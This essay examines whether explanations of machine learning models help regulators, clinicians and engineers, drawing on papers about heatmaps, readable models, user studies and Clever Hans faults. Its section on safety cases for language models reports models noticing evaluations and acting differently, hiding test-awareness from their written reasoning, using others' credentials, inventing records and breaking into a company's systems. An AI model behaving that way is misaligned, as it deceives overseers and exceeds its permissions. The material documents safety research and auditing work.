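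A process is reliable only for some range of cases, and somebody has to choose that range. A model may be reliable for pneumonia patients in hospital, unreliable for asthmatics at home, and reliable for young people without other diseases. To choose the range correctly, people must know which differences between cases affect the model's reliability. They could learn this from an explanation, or from tests on each group if they have thought of the groups to test.

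Two papers from 2021 share Rudin's distrust of post-hoc explanations but draw a different conclusion. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that a heatmap over a chest X-ray may highlight the right part of the lung but doesn't show whether the model responded to signs of disease there or to something irrelevant in the same place. The doctor is likely to assume it responded to disease. Instead of explanations for individual patients, Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation, including on data from elsewhere. Babic and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, argue that post-hoc explanations give users a false sense of understanding, and that regulators should concentrate on safety and effectiveness and require clinical trials more often.

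Rudin gives an extreme example in which the heatmap explaining why a photograph would be labeled a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the heatmap explaining why it would be labeled a flute. Demonstrations usually include only the heatmap for the correct label, so the audience doesn't see the problem.

This is a strong objection to approving a model because its heatmaps look sensible, but a weaker one to using a heatmap to decide what to test. If a heatmap highlights the corner of an X-ray where the machine prints its label, a tester can cover the label and measure how the model's output changes. Verification then depends on the test result, so a misleading heatmap wastes some time but doesn't get a bad model approved.

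### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Much of the dispute between Rudin and London depends on whether a hospital has to give up accuracy to get a model it can understand. If it does, the weaker model's mistakes will harm some patients, and London thinks that being able to understand the model doesn't justify that harm. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, at least as a general rule. She points out that a well-known graph of it, from the American defence research agency DARPA, contains no data and has no units on its axes.

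Her claim is strongest for structured data, where each column of a table has a natural meaning, such as age or number of arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped the team more than the choice of algorithm, because they could correct faults in the data and train again. Their most accurate models were simple. She reports that a list of three rules using only age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. The additive models for pneumonia and hospital readmission also matched or beat the black boxes that Caruana and colleagues tried.

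These comparisons don't establish that a readable model always exists. Experts in building readable models made them, and a hospital without such experts may do worse. COMPAS is also easy to match if rearrest is hard to predict. But the comparisons do shift the burden of proof for tabular data, so a developer who wants to use a black box should first try to build a readable model and report the difference in accuracy. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* says most people never try this.

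Images are harder because a single pixel has no meaning that a doctor could check, so a short rule about pixels would help nobody. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, rate linear models as easy to interpret but poor at complex problems with many inputs, where neural networks do well. Rudin concedes that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision, but maintains that designers can build some forms of interpretability into such networks without losing accuracy. For example, a network can compare parts of a new case with earlier cases. That makes part of the computation readable, though the network still has to learn what counts as similar.

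No interpretable model seems to perform nearly as well as a large language model on open-ended text. An approver must therefore choose between a black box and no model, and Rudin's advice to use an interpretable model instead does not provide a third option.

### What certifiers ask for

Aviation regulators have long had to approve software whose failure could kill people, and their methods depend on reading the software. According to Tambon and colleagues, the main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, requires tests of all the conditions that contribute to a decision in the program. This makes sense when engineers have written the decisions as instructions. The code of a neural network is mostly multiplication and addition, so a few tests can run all of it and reveal almost nothing about what the network has learned.

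Delseny and colleagues, a working group with members from Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railways, listed explainability as one of seven main challenges in certifying machine learning. The others were robustness, verifiability, data quality, resilience, specifying a task, and estimating the probability of failure. Tambon and colleagues reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and also treated explainability as one of six areas. They found that no certification method for machine learning existed yet.

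The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since published guidance on machine learning, with a second edition in 2024. EASA asks for explanations for the engineers and investigators who examine a system, and for the people who use it in operation. It also asks for evidence about the data, the training process and the system's performance. EASA recognises that applicants may not be able to explain a system's inner workings well enough. This need not end the application, but EASA expects them to deal with the remaining risk in other ways, such as monitoring.

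Medical regulators take an approach closer to London's position than to Rudin's. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its British and Canadian counterparts published transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The regulators want manufacturers to tell users about a device's purpose, development and performance, and about its logic where that information is available. In earlier principles, they called for testing under clinically relevant conditions and monitoring after release. The FDA also lets manufacturers include a plan for future changes to a model in the original application, which partly answers the worry about drift.

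### Safety cases for language models

For the most capable language models, developers and governments have borrowed the idea of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The definition does not specify what evidence the argument uses.

The simplest argument that a model is safe doesn't require explaining how it works. When AISI, the British government's AI institute, was planning its work on safety cases, it wrote that the models of the time lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. Capability tests were therefore enough, since nobody needs to know whether a model would do something it can't do. That argument gets weaker as models improve. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems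 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in makes it harder to rest a safety case on what models can't do, though it doesn't show that the agents could cause an irreversible loss of control.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment.

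The proposed evidence is mostly about behaviour. The blogger thezvi lists its main headings in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026). Those on alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend, include standard tests, worst-case stress tests and checks for whether models recognise when they are being tested. Others cover containment, monitoring, staff dissent and approval by senior managers. Monitoring includes the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. This text counts as an explanation only to the extent that it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer.

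OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise describes three approaches that don't require anyone to look at what happens inside the model: fixed sets of tests, observation of models during training and use, and other AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records, and the company builds fixed tests from such findings. It concedes that nobody can test a model in every situation.

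Unlike the pneumonia models, a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, though not necessarily better. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests remained informative. Even so, the finding gives the original argument for explanation a new basis, because test data can mislead when a model can distinguish them from real use, as well as by sharing the flaws of the training data.

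Examining a model's internal activity can reveal things that a transcript alone would not show. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn the internal activity of another into a written description, and a further model to reconstruct the activity from that description. If the reconstruction succeeds, the description must carry much of the information in the activity. The team used the method when auditing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model represented itself as being in a test but this never appeared in its text.

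The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful, so a description could be fluent but partly wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods, including changes to the prompts. The descriptions gave them ideas of what to look for, and ordinary testing provided some of the confirmation.

Anthropic now gives this kind of evidence more weight. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that people may become less able to catch problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model and its testing, reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team also investigates cases where models have misbehaved, including attacks on real computer systems,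 and often has to work out what drove a model's decision.

OpenAI has begun to add such evidence from outside through agreements it signed in November 2026 with four independent assessors, whose first assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Apollo will draw on training records, attempts to provoke sabotage and evidence from internal use. Only the fourth assessor, Goodfire, focuses on the internal workings of models. Testing and observation still make up most of the evidence, and explanation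 is used mainly to find problems that tests might miss.

Researchers disagree about how much further explanation could go. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that Nick Cammarata of Goodfire re-examined GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. He had interpreted 1.7% of them in 2023, but with newer AI tools he estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that a neuron with a harmless meaning could still contribute to something dangerous in combination with others, so a complete picture would be hard to guarantee. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Nanda's team had already moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. An approver who wants to rule out every dangerous tendency therefore faces the same difficulty with explanations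 as with tests, because either can reveal a fault but finding none doesn't prove the model is free of them.

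## Does seeing an explanation help people catch a model's mistakes?

An approver may have months to study a model, but a doctor using it has to decide whether to accept its output for a particular patient. Samek and colleagues expected doctors to recognise a false pattern as soon as an explanation showed it to them. Researchers have since run many experiments on whether explanations improve people's decisions, and the average benefit is very small.

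Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of classification tasks with right or wrong answers. People who saw a model's output with an explanation did better than people who worked alone, by 0.52 standard deviations. Most of this gain seems to come from the output, because among 7,706 participants who all had a model's help, those who also saw explanations did better by only 0.09 standard deviations. On a task where scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, that is less than one point. The difference was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which could easily be chance, and 0.28 in those with the highest. The type of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples) made no significant difference.

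Haag counted all correct decisions together, whether the model was right or wrong. A small average effect could therefore come from a large benefit in one kind of case and a large harm in the other.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Over-reliance means accepting a model's wrong outputs, and researchers usually measure it as the share of wrong outputs that people accept. Under-reliance means rejecting correct outputs. Users can reduce either error by making more of the other, so an experiment needs to measure both.

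Suppose a model and a doctor each get 80 of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses right, and the doctor is as accurate on the cases the model gets wrong as on those it gets right. Without explanations, she follows the model on half the cases and judges the rest herself. Explanations make the model more convincing, so she follows it on three quarters of the cases, whether it is right or wrong.

| Out of 100 cases | Without explanations | With explanations |
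|---|---|---|
| Doctor is right when the model is right (80 cases) | 72 | 76 |
| Doctor is right when the model is wrong (20 cases) | 8 | 4 |
| Total right | 80 | 80 |
| Over-reliance | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Under-reliance | 8 of 80 (10%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The explanations help her on four cases and hurt her on four others, so her total stays the same. To improve it, the explanations would have to affect her trust in right and wrong outputs differently. If she followed three quarters of the right outputs but only one quarter of the wrong ones, she would get 88 cases right.

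The result also depends on how accurate the model is. If it were right 90% of the time, the same indiscriminate rise in trust would raise her accuracy from 85% to 87.5%, still below the 90% she would get by always deferring to the model. An experimenter might conclude that the explanations had helped her understand the model, when they had only made her defer to it more often.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this problem in earlier studies that seemed to favour explanations. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 51% right alone and 75% with a model's help, but the model got 87% right by itself. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and models were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission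 test. Some worked alone. The others saw the model's answer and its stated confidence, and some of these also saw an explanation. The explanations highlighted text that supported the answer for the reviews, and gave a short written argument for the logic questions.

On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the model scored 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation scored 88%. People with a model's help also beat both the model and unaided people on the other two tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve scores on any of the three.

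When the model was right, people who saw an explanation of its answer tended to do better. When it was wrong, they did worse on the beer reviews and the logic questions, much like the doctor in the example. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the model was wrong, possibly because most people could easily see its mistakes. Each set of 50 reviews contained only eight wrong outputs, so the differences between tasks may depend on which eight they were.

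### Clinicians with a biased model

Results from online workers judging beer reviews may not apply to doctors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who worked in hospitals in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw only the predictions. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Two of the nine cases had no prediction, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy.

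The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, and the heatmaps exposed the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes heatmaps that, for patients over 80, highlighted low bone density, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

When clinicians saw a normal model's predictions with heatmaps, their accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their unaided level, though this includes the benefit of the predictions. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding heatmaps recovered only about 2.3 points of that loss, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit from heatmaps, but most of the loss remained.

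This is almost a direct test of the 2017 prediction. The clinicians had medical training and a picture showing that the model was relying on the wrong area, and many still followed it. Perhaps the picture was too hard to interpret. A highlighted bone shows which area the model used, but the clinician has to work out that the model is responding to the patient's age instead of the lungs. These were also written cases, and a clinician at the bedside could examine the patient again or order another test.

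A smaller experiment with specialists had a similar result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap added. The last increase was not statistically significant, and some of it could have come from extra time with the scans, since the heatmap came last.

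### A formula that everyone could read

Rudin and other critics of post-hoc explanation might blame the heatmaps and recommend a readable model instead. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested such models in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), with formulas much like the lender's. The explanation people saw was necessarily faithful, because the formula was the model.

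In four experiments with 3,800 online participants, people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw its formula, and others saw the same predictions without it. The short formula used two inputs, adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while a longer one used eight. People who saw the short formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used an eight-input model without seeing its formula, although most people would have done better by copying the model.

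The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet. The formula added over a million dollars for the bathrooms and so priced the apartment far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see a formula stayed closer to this price than people with a black box. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to ordinary American levels, had the same result.

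In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the harm from seeing the formula disappeared. The harm returned in the fourth, except among participants who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning also moved people's estimates further from the model's inflated price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. The warning didn't explain how the model worked, so a separate program that detects unusual cases could give the same warning for a black-box model.

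This is limited evidence about hospitals. The participants were not property experts, they used one kind of model, and the three-bathroom apartment was invented, so it had no true price. For a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, seeing the formula did not significantly change how far people's estimates were from the model's price.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had themselves found the fault by noticing the formula's large weight on bathrooms. They then designed apartments to exploit it, which they say would have been harder with a black box. Similarly, the doctors who questioned the asthma rule were discussing a pattern in a group of patients and had no case to decide. A readable model may therefore protect patients better when experts study it before approval than when a busy user sees it beside each prediction.

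### When explanations make checking cheap

Explanations reduce over-reliance in some conditions. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an output against the benefit of getting the answer right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will just accept the output.

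One experiment used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the route to that exit highlighted on the maze, and if the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. Among 340 participants, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and also seemed to raise accuracy. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but checking whether a highlighted route crosses a wall is much quicker.

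When Vasconcelos and colleagues wrote the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong answers than with the highlighted route, and about as many as with no explanation. The list contained the same information, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

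In one version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, and a program that can detect a crossed wall could also withhold the wrong answer. But the result suggests that people will reject an output once they know it is wrong, so the difficulty is helping them recognize the error.

Unlike most explanations of AI models, the maze route proves the answer, because an exit is correct if an unbroken path leads to it. This is true even if the AI didn't find the exit by following that path, and the simulated AI had no reasoning to describe. The participants benefited from evidence about the maze, so an unfaithful explanation would have helped them just as much if it showed a valid path.

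Some real tasks offer similar evidence. A program that answers a question about a long contract can point to the relevant clause, and a lawyer can read the clause much faster than the contract. But a heatmap doesn't prove that a patient has pneumonia, and a list of contributions to a credit score doesn't prove that an applicant will default. In these cases, the user has to read the explanation and still judge the case themselves.

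### Better explanations or better-trained users

Supporters of explanation can reply that these experiments used poor explanations and people who had not learned to use them. Jabbour concludes that the explanations in her own study were poor, and calls for tools that communicate a model's reasons in a way clinicians can understand. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, offers some support for this view. It describes a study in which clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review also links over-reliance to very reassuring explanations and to time pressure, which hospitals can't always avoid.

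But more polished explanations don't necessarily solve the problem. In case the automatic highlights were too crude, Bansal and colleagues had a person select the most convincing passages in the reviews, but accuracy did not improve significantly. Clearer explanations can also increase over-reliance. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who used explanation interfaces felt they understood the system better and trusted it more, which partly accounted for their greater over-reliance. Participants who scored higher on an objective test of which features mattered made better decisions with the AI, so actual understanding may still help, though this was only a correlation.

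The point about training is harder to settle. A neurosurgeon knows brain scans but may know little about how heatmaps fail, and a short experiment can't show what a year of practice with feedback would do. Haag also left out studies in which people saw explanations only after a task, to help them learn for the next one. But the reply is testable only if its supporters specify in advance what counts as a good explanation or a trained user. Vasconcelos and colleagues did this when they predicted that explanations would help more as they became easier to check.

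A hospital can also make people think before they accept an output, for instance by delaying the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct outputs. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that let its staff choose the design they liked most could well catch fewer mistakes.

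## Do explanations help engineers find and fix a model's faults?

An engineer can study a model for weeks, change it and run it again, so explanations are more likely to help here than at a hospital bedside. The engineer has to find out what the model relies on, decide whether it should rely on that, and change the data or the model if it shouldn't. An attribution method can help directly only with the first step. Whether the model should rely on something depends on the task, and a heatmap doesn't show how to fix the model.

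### Two ways to draw a heatmap

Samek and colleagues present two attribution methods in their 2017 paper. Sensitivity analysis measures how strongly the model's score responds to a tiny change in each input:

Rᵢ = |∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ|

Here f(x) is the score for a label such as "rooster", xᵢ is one input, such as a pixel, and Rᵢ is the relevance the method gives to that input. The derivative, also called the gradient, is large if a small change to the pixel would move the score a lot.

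Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the score itself and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time, until every pixel has a share:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [xⱼwⱼₖ / (Σⱼ xⱼwⱼₖ + ε)] × Rₖ

Each neuron k in the upper layer has already received some relevance, Rₖ. It divides Rₖ among the neurons j that feed it, in proportion to each one's output xⱼ times the connecting weight wⱼₖ. The small number ε prevents division by zero. If ε is zero, the relevance in each layer adds up to the original score.

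Suppose a neuron multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. With inputs of 1 and 4 and weights of 3 and 1, its output is 3 + 4 = 7.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 4 |
| Weight | 3 | 1 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 3 | 1 |
| Relevance propagation | 3 | 4 |

Sensitivity analysis ranks A first because raising A by one unit adds 3 to the output, while raising B by one unit adds only 1. Relevance propagation ranks B first because B contributed 4 of the output's 7 units. Both calculations are correct, but an engineer who confuses them will look for the fault in the wrong place. In Samek and colleagues' rooster photograph, yellow flowers hide part of the bird. Sensitivity analysis highlights the flowers because changing those pixels could reveal more of the rooster and raise the score. An engineer who thought the heatmap showed which pixels had contributed to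 the score might start looking for a bias towards flowers.

Samek and colleagues compared the methods by replacing patches of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, starting with those each method ranked most relevant, and averaging the results over 5,040 images. The network's score fell faster when they followed the ranking from relevance propagation. Deleting words from 4,154 documents gave the same result. This is good evidence that relevance propagation finds the inputs that support a score, although the method was designed for that task. The random patches also weaken the test because they produce images unlike any the network saw in training, which may explain some of the fall in the score.

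The basic rule gives extreme values when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the weights were 3 and −0.7, the contributions would be 3 and −2.8, which add up to 0.2. A neuron with one unit of relevance to pass on would then give 15 units to A and −14 to B. These add up to one, but an engineer can learn very little from them. A variant called the alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. In its simplest setting it ignores the negative ones, so A would get the whole unit and B nothing. The resulting heatmaps look cleaner but leave out all the evidence against the label.

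### The horse and the source tag

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Hans seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. *Clever Hans* has become the name for right answers reached through a misleading cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see the person's face. Investigators discovered this by hiding the cue and observing his behaviour, without needing to examine what was happening inside the horse.

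The best-known machine example of the Clever Hans effect comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The paper studied two image classifiers trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both recognised horses very accurately. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's were often brightest in the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a line of text naming their source.

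The team then edited pictures to test the suspicion raised by the heatmap. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older classifier's decision and hardly affected the neural network. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These results confirmed that the older classifier relied on the tag. Nobody seems to have noticed the tags earlier, since people rarely look through thousands of photographs one by one.

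Looking at heatmaps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups similar heatmaps across a whole dataset. It sorted the older classifier's horse pictures into four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two it relied on the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The program also found a fault in the neural network, which had seemed sound. To make photographs square, the engineers had filled in the borders, and for aeroplanes this padding was usually plain blue sky. The network had learned to use the padding, and changing it strongly affected the network's output. People had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object in the collection and missed this.

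It can be harder to decide whether a model *should* rely on something than it is with a stray line of text. Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a network that played a video game version of pinball better than people do. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. This would end the game on a real machine, but it is a good strategy under the program's rules, so someone who only wants a high score has nothing to fix.

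### Snow, X-rays and borrowed models

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, tested whether explanations change what people think of a bad model. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using only pictures in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. Then they showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. The classifier had mislabelled two of the animals, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw explanations that highlighted the snowy background, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

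That is a large change, but the test was easy. The researchers had planted the fault, anyone could see it, and both wrong predictions pointed to it. Nearly half of the students already suspected it before they saw any explanation. The experiment also had no comparison group that looked at the predictions a second time without explanations.

Models for detecting COVID-19 had a similar fault that nobody had planted. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that networks which did extremely well on new X-rays from the same sources as their training data did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Testing on those X-rays exposed the failure, and heatmaps suggested a cause, since they often highlighted text markers and the edges of the image.

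A fault like this can spread when many engineers build on the same model. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues examined models that learn from data without labels for a particular task. One of them, PubMedCLIP, turns medical images into lists of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. Engineers can then train a small classifier on those numbers. Kauffmann and colleagues combined 2,597 X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 X-rays from a GitHub collection, some with COVID-19 and some without. Their classifier reached an accuracy of 88.6%, giving equal weight to patients with and without the disease.

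| X-rays tested | Accuracy (both groups weighted equally) |
|---|---|
| All | 88.6% |
| GitHub only | 75.2% |
| National Institutes of Health only (no COVID-19 cases) | 100% |

On the GitHub images, the classifier wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the people who didn't have it. To find out why, the team used a version of relevance propagation that shows which parts of two images make a model treat them as similar. For pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients, those parts were the written annotations. PubMedCLIP had treated the images as similar for a reason unrelated to the lungs, and any other classifier built on it could have the same fault.

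Earlier work on models that detect unusual images suggested that such faults are common. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports that every model it studied relied on the wrong features in at least some cases.

### Choosing between equally accurate models

Samek and colleagues argued that if two models are equally accurate but use different features, only explainability can identify the more appropriate one. Lapuschkin's horse classifiers support the premise, as do SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two of the models that Kauffmann and colleagues tested on photographs of 16 kinds of fish. Classifiers built on them got 82.2% and 83.1% right, so an engineer going by accuracy would slightly prefer Barlow Twins. Explanations showed that both models responded to the people in the pictures, who were often holding the fish, and hardly at all to the fish. When the team kept only pictures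 with people in them and balanced the kinds of fish, accuracy fell to 78.6% for SimCLR and 75.6% for Barlow Twins, making SimCLR the more accurate of the two.

But another accuracy figure showed which model was better in those conditions. An engineer who suspected that people in the pictures mattered could have run this test without any explanation. The claim that choosing a model *requires* explainability is therefore too strong, though explanations can suggest which further test to run.

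The same goes for the X-rays. Splitting the results by source was enough to reveal the 40% error rate, and it measured the harm, which a heatmap can't do. But the engineer had to know where each image came from and think of splitting the results that way. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that their explanations needed neither the source of the images nor a particular diagnostic task. This is an advantage when records are poor, as they often are in datasets assembled from the internet.

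Some faults don't correspond to any group in the existing data. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple model that inspects factory products by comparing each photograph with pictures of flawless ones. Explanations showed that it relied partly on very fine detail in the background. When the team switched to a method of shrinking the photographs that improves image quality but smooths away such detail, the share of defective products that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. Dividing the original test pictures into groups would not have exposed this fault, because they had all been shrunk by the old method.

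### Heatmaps that ignore the model

All of these successes depend on heatmaps that reflect what the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the top layer and working down. This destroys what the network has learned, so an explanation of its behaviour ought to change completely.

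When the researchers scrambled parts of the network, the plain gradient, which is the basis of sensitivity analysis, changed. Grad-CAM, a popular method that highlights regions instead of single pixels, changed too. But the heatmaps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without any access to the model. A sharp outline of a bird would therefore look like a convincing reason for the answer "bird" even if the network had learned nothing.

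In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled a shirt, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still produced heatmaps that highlighted plausible parts of the picture.

Relevance propagation has a more complicated record. For many common networks, its basic rule gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient, as in the neuron above, where 1 × 3 = 3 and 4 × 1 = 4. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network, heatmaps of this kind lost their pattern of positive and negative values almost at once, but the bird remained visible. This is because the input is a factor in the product, so a bright pixel tends to get a large number whatever the weights are. An engineer who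 compared the signs and sizes of the numbers would notice that something was wrong, but one who only looked at the picture might not.

The variants that keep only positive contributions did worse. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, found that several of them, including one that corresponds to the simplest setting of the alpha-beta rule, were insensitive to the weights in a network's upper layers. To see how this can happen, suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance straight down and 40% across to the other side. If all the relevance starts on the left, the left side has 60% after one layer, 52% after two and 50.4% after three. If it all starts on the right, the left side has 49.6% after three layers. The two heatmaps are then nearly identical, although they began from opposite answers. Negative contributions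 could preserve the difference, but these variants discard them.

A method can pass such tests without being faithful, since a heatmap could change whenever the weights change and still highlight the wrong pixels. The tests are useful because they are easy to run and can rule out a method before an engineer relies on it.

### Finding a fault that nobody suspects

In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues also planted faults and checked whether explanations revealed them. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then classified pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them with 97% accuracy. All the attribution methods they tried gave weight to the background, so the heatmaps contained evidence of the fault.

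To create another fault, the researchers gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label. The heatmap for a mislabelled picture looked much like the one for the same picture with the right label, so heatmaps would not help an engineer find the mistakes.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. They firmly rejected models that gave obviously wrong answers, mostly citing those answers as the reason. Most noticed that the heatmap for the model that relied on backgrounds didn't highlight what they expected. Even so, their ratings of it varied widely, with a median of 2 or 3 depending on the type of heatmap, and some still recommended it.

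These people had pictures containing the misleading feature, but in real work an engineer may not know what to look for or which pictures contain it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand and knee X-rays and pictures of dogs. They trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned the fault, they added the feature to pictures that lacked it and counted how often the model switched to the associated label. They called a model faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time and normal if it switched less than 10%.

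When the researchers knew which feature to check, attribution methods could detect the tag and the stripes but were worse at detecting the blur. The heatmaps also sometimes highlighted a tag when the model didn't rely on it, which could lead an engineer to repair a fault that wasn't there. When the researchers used only pictures without the feature, they could not reliably tell faulty models from normal ones.

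A further 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, judged whether a dog classifier was fit for use. Some saw heatmaps, some saw the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction, and some saw a measure of how much the model relied on a named concept such as "stripes". A control group saw only predictions. The researchers warned some participants about possible misleading features and told others nothing. None of the explanations helped people detect the fault unless they had been warned, and even then only the concept measure helped, and only for visible features.

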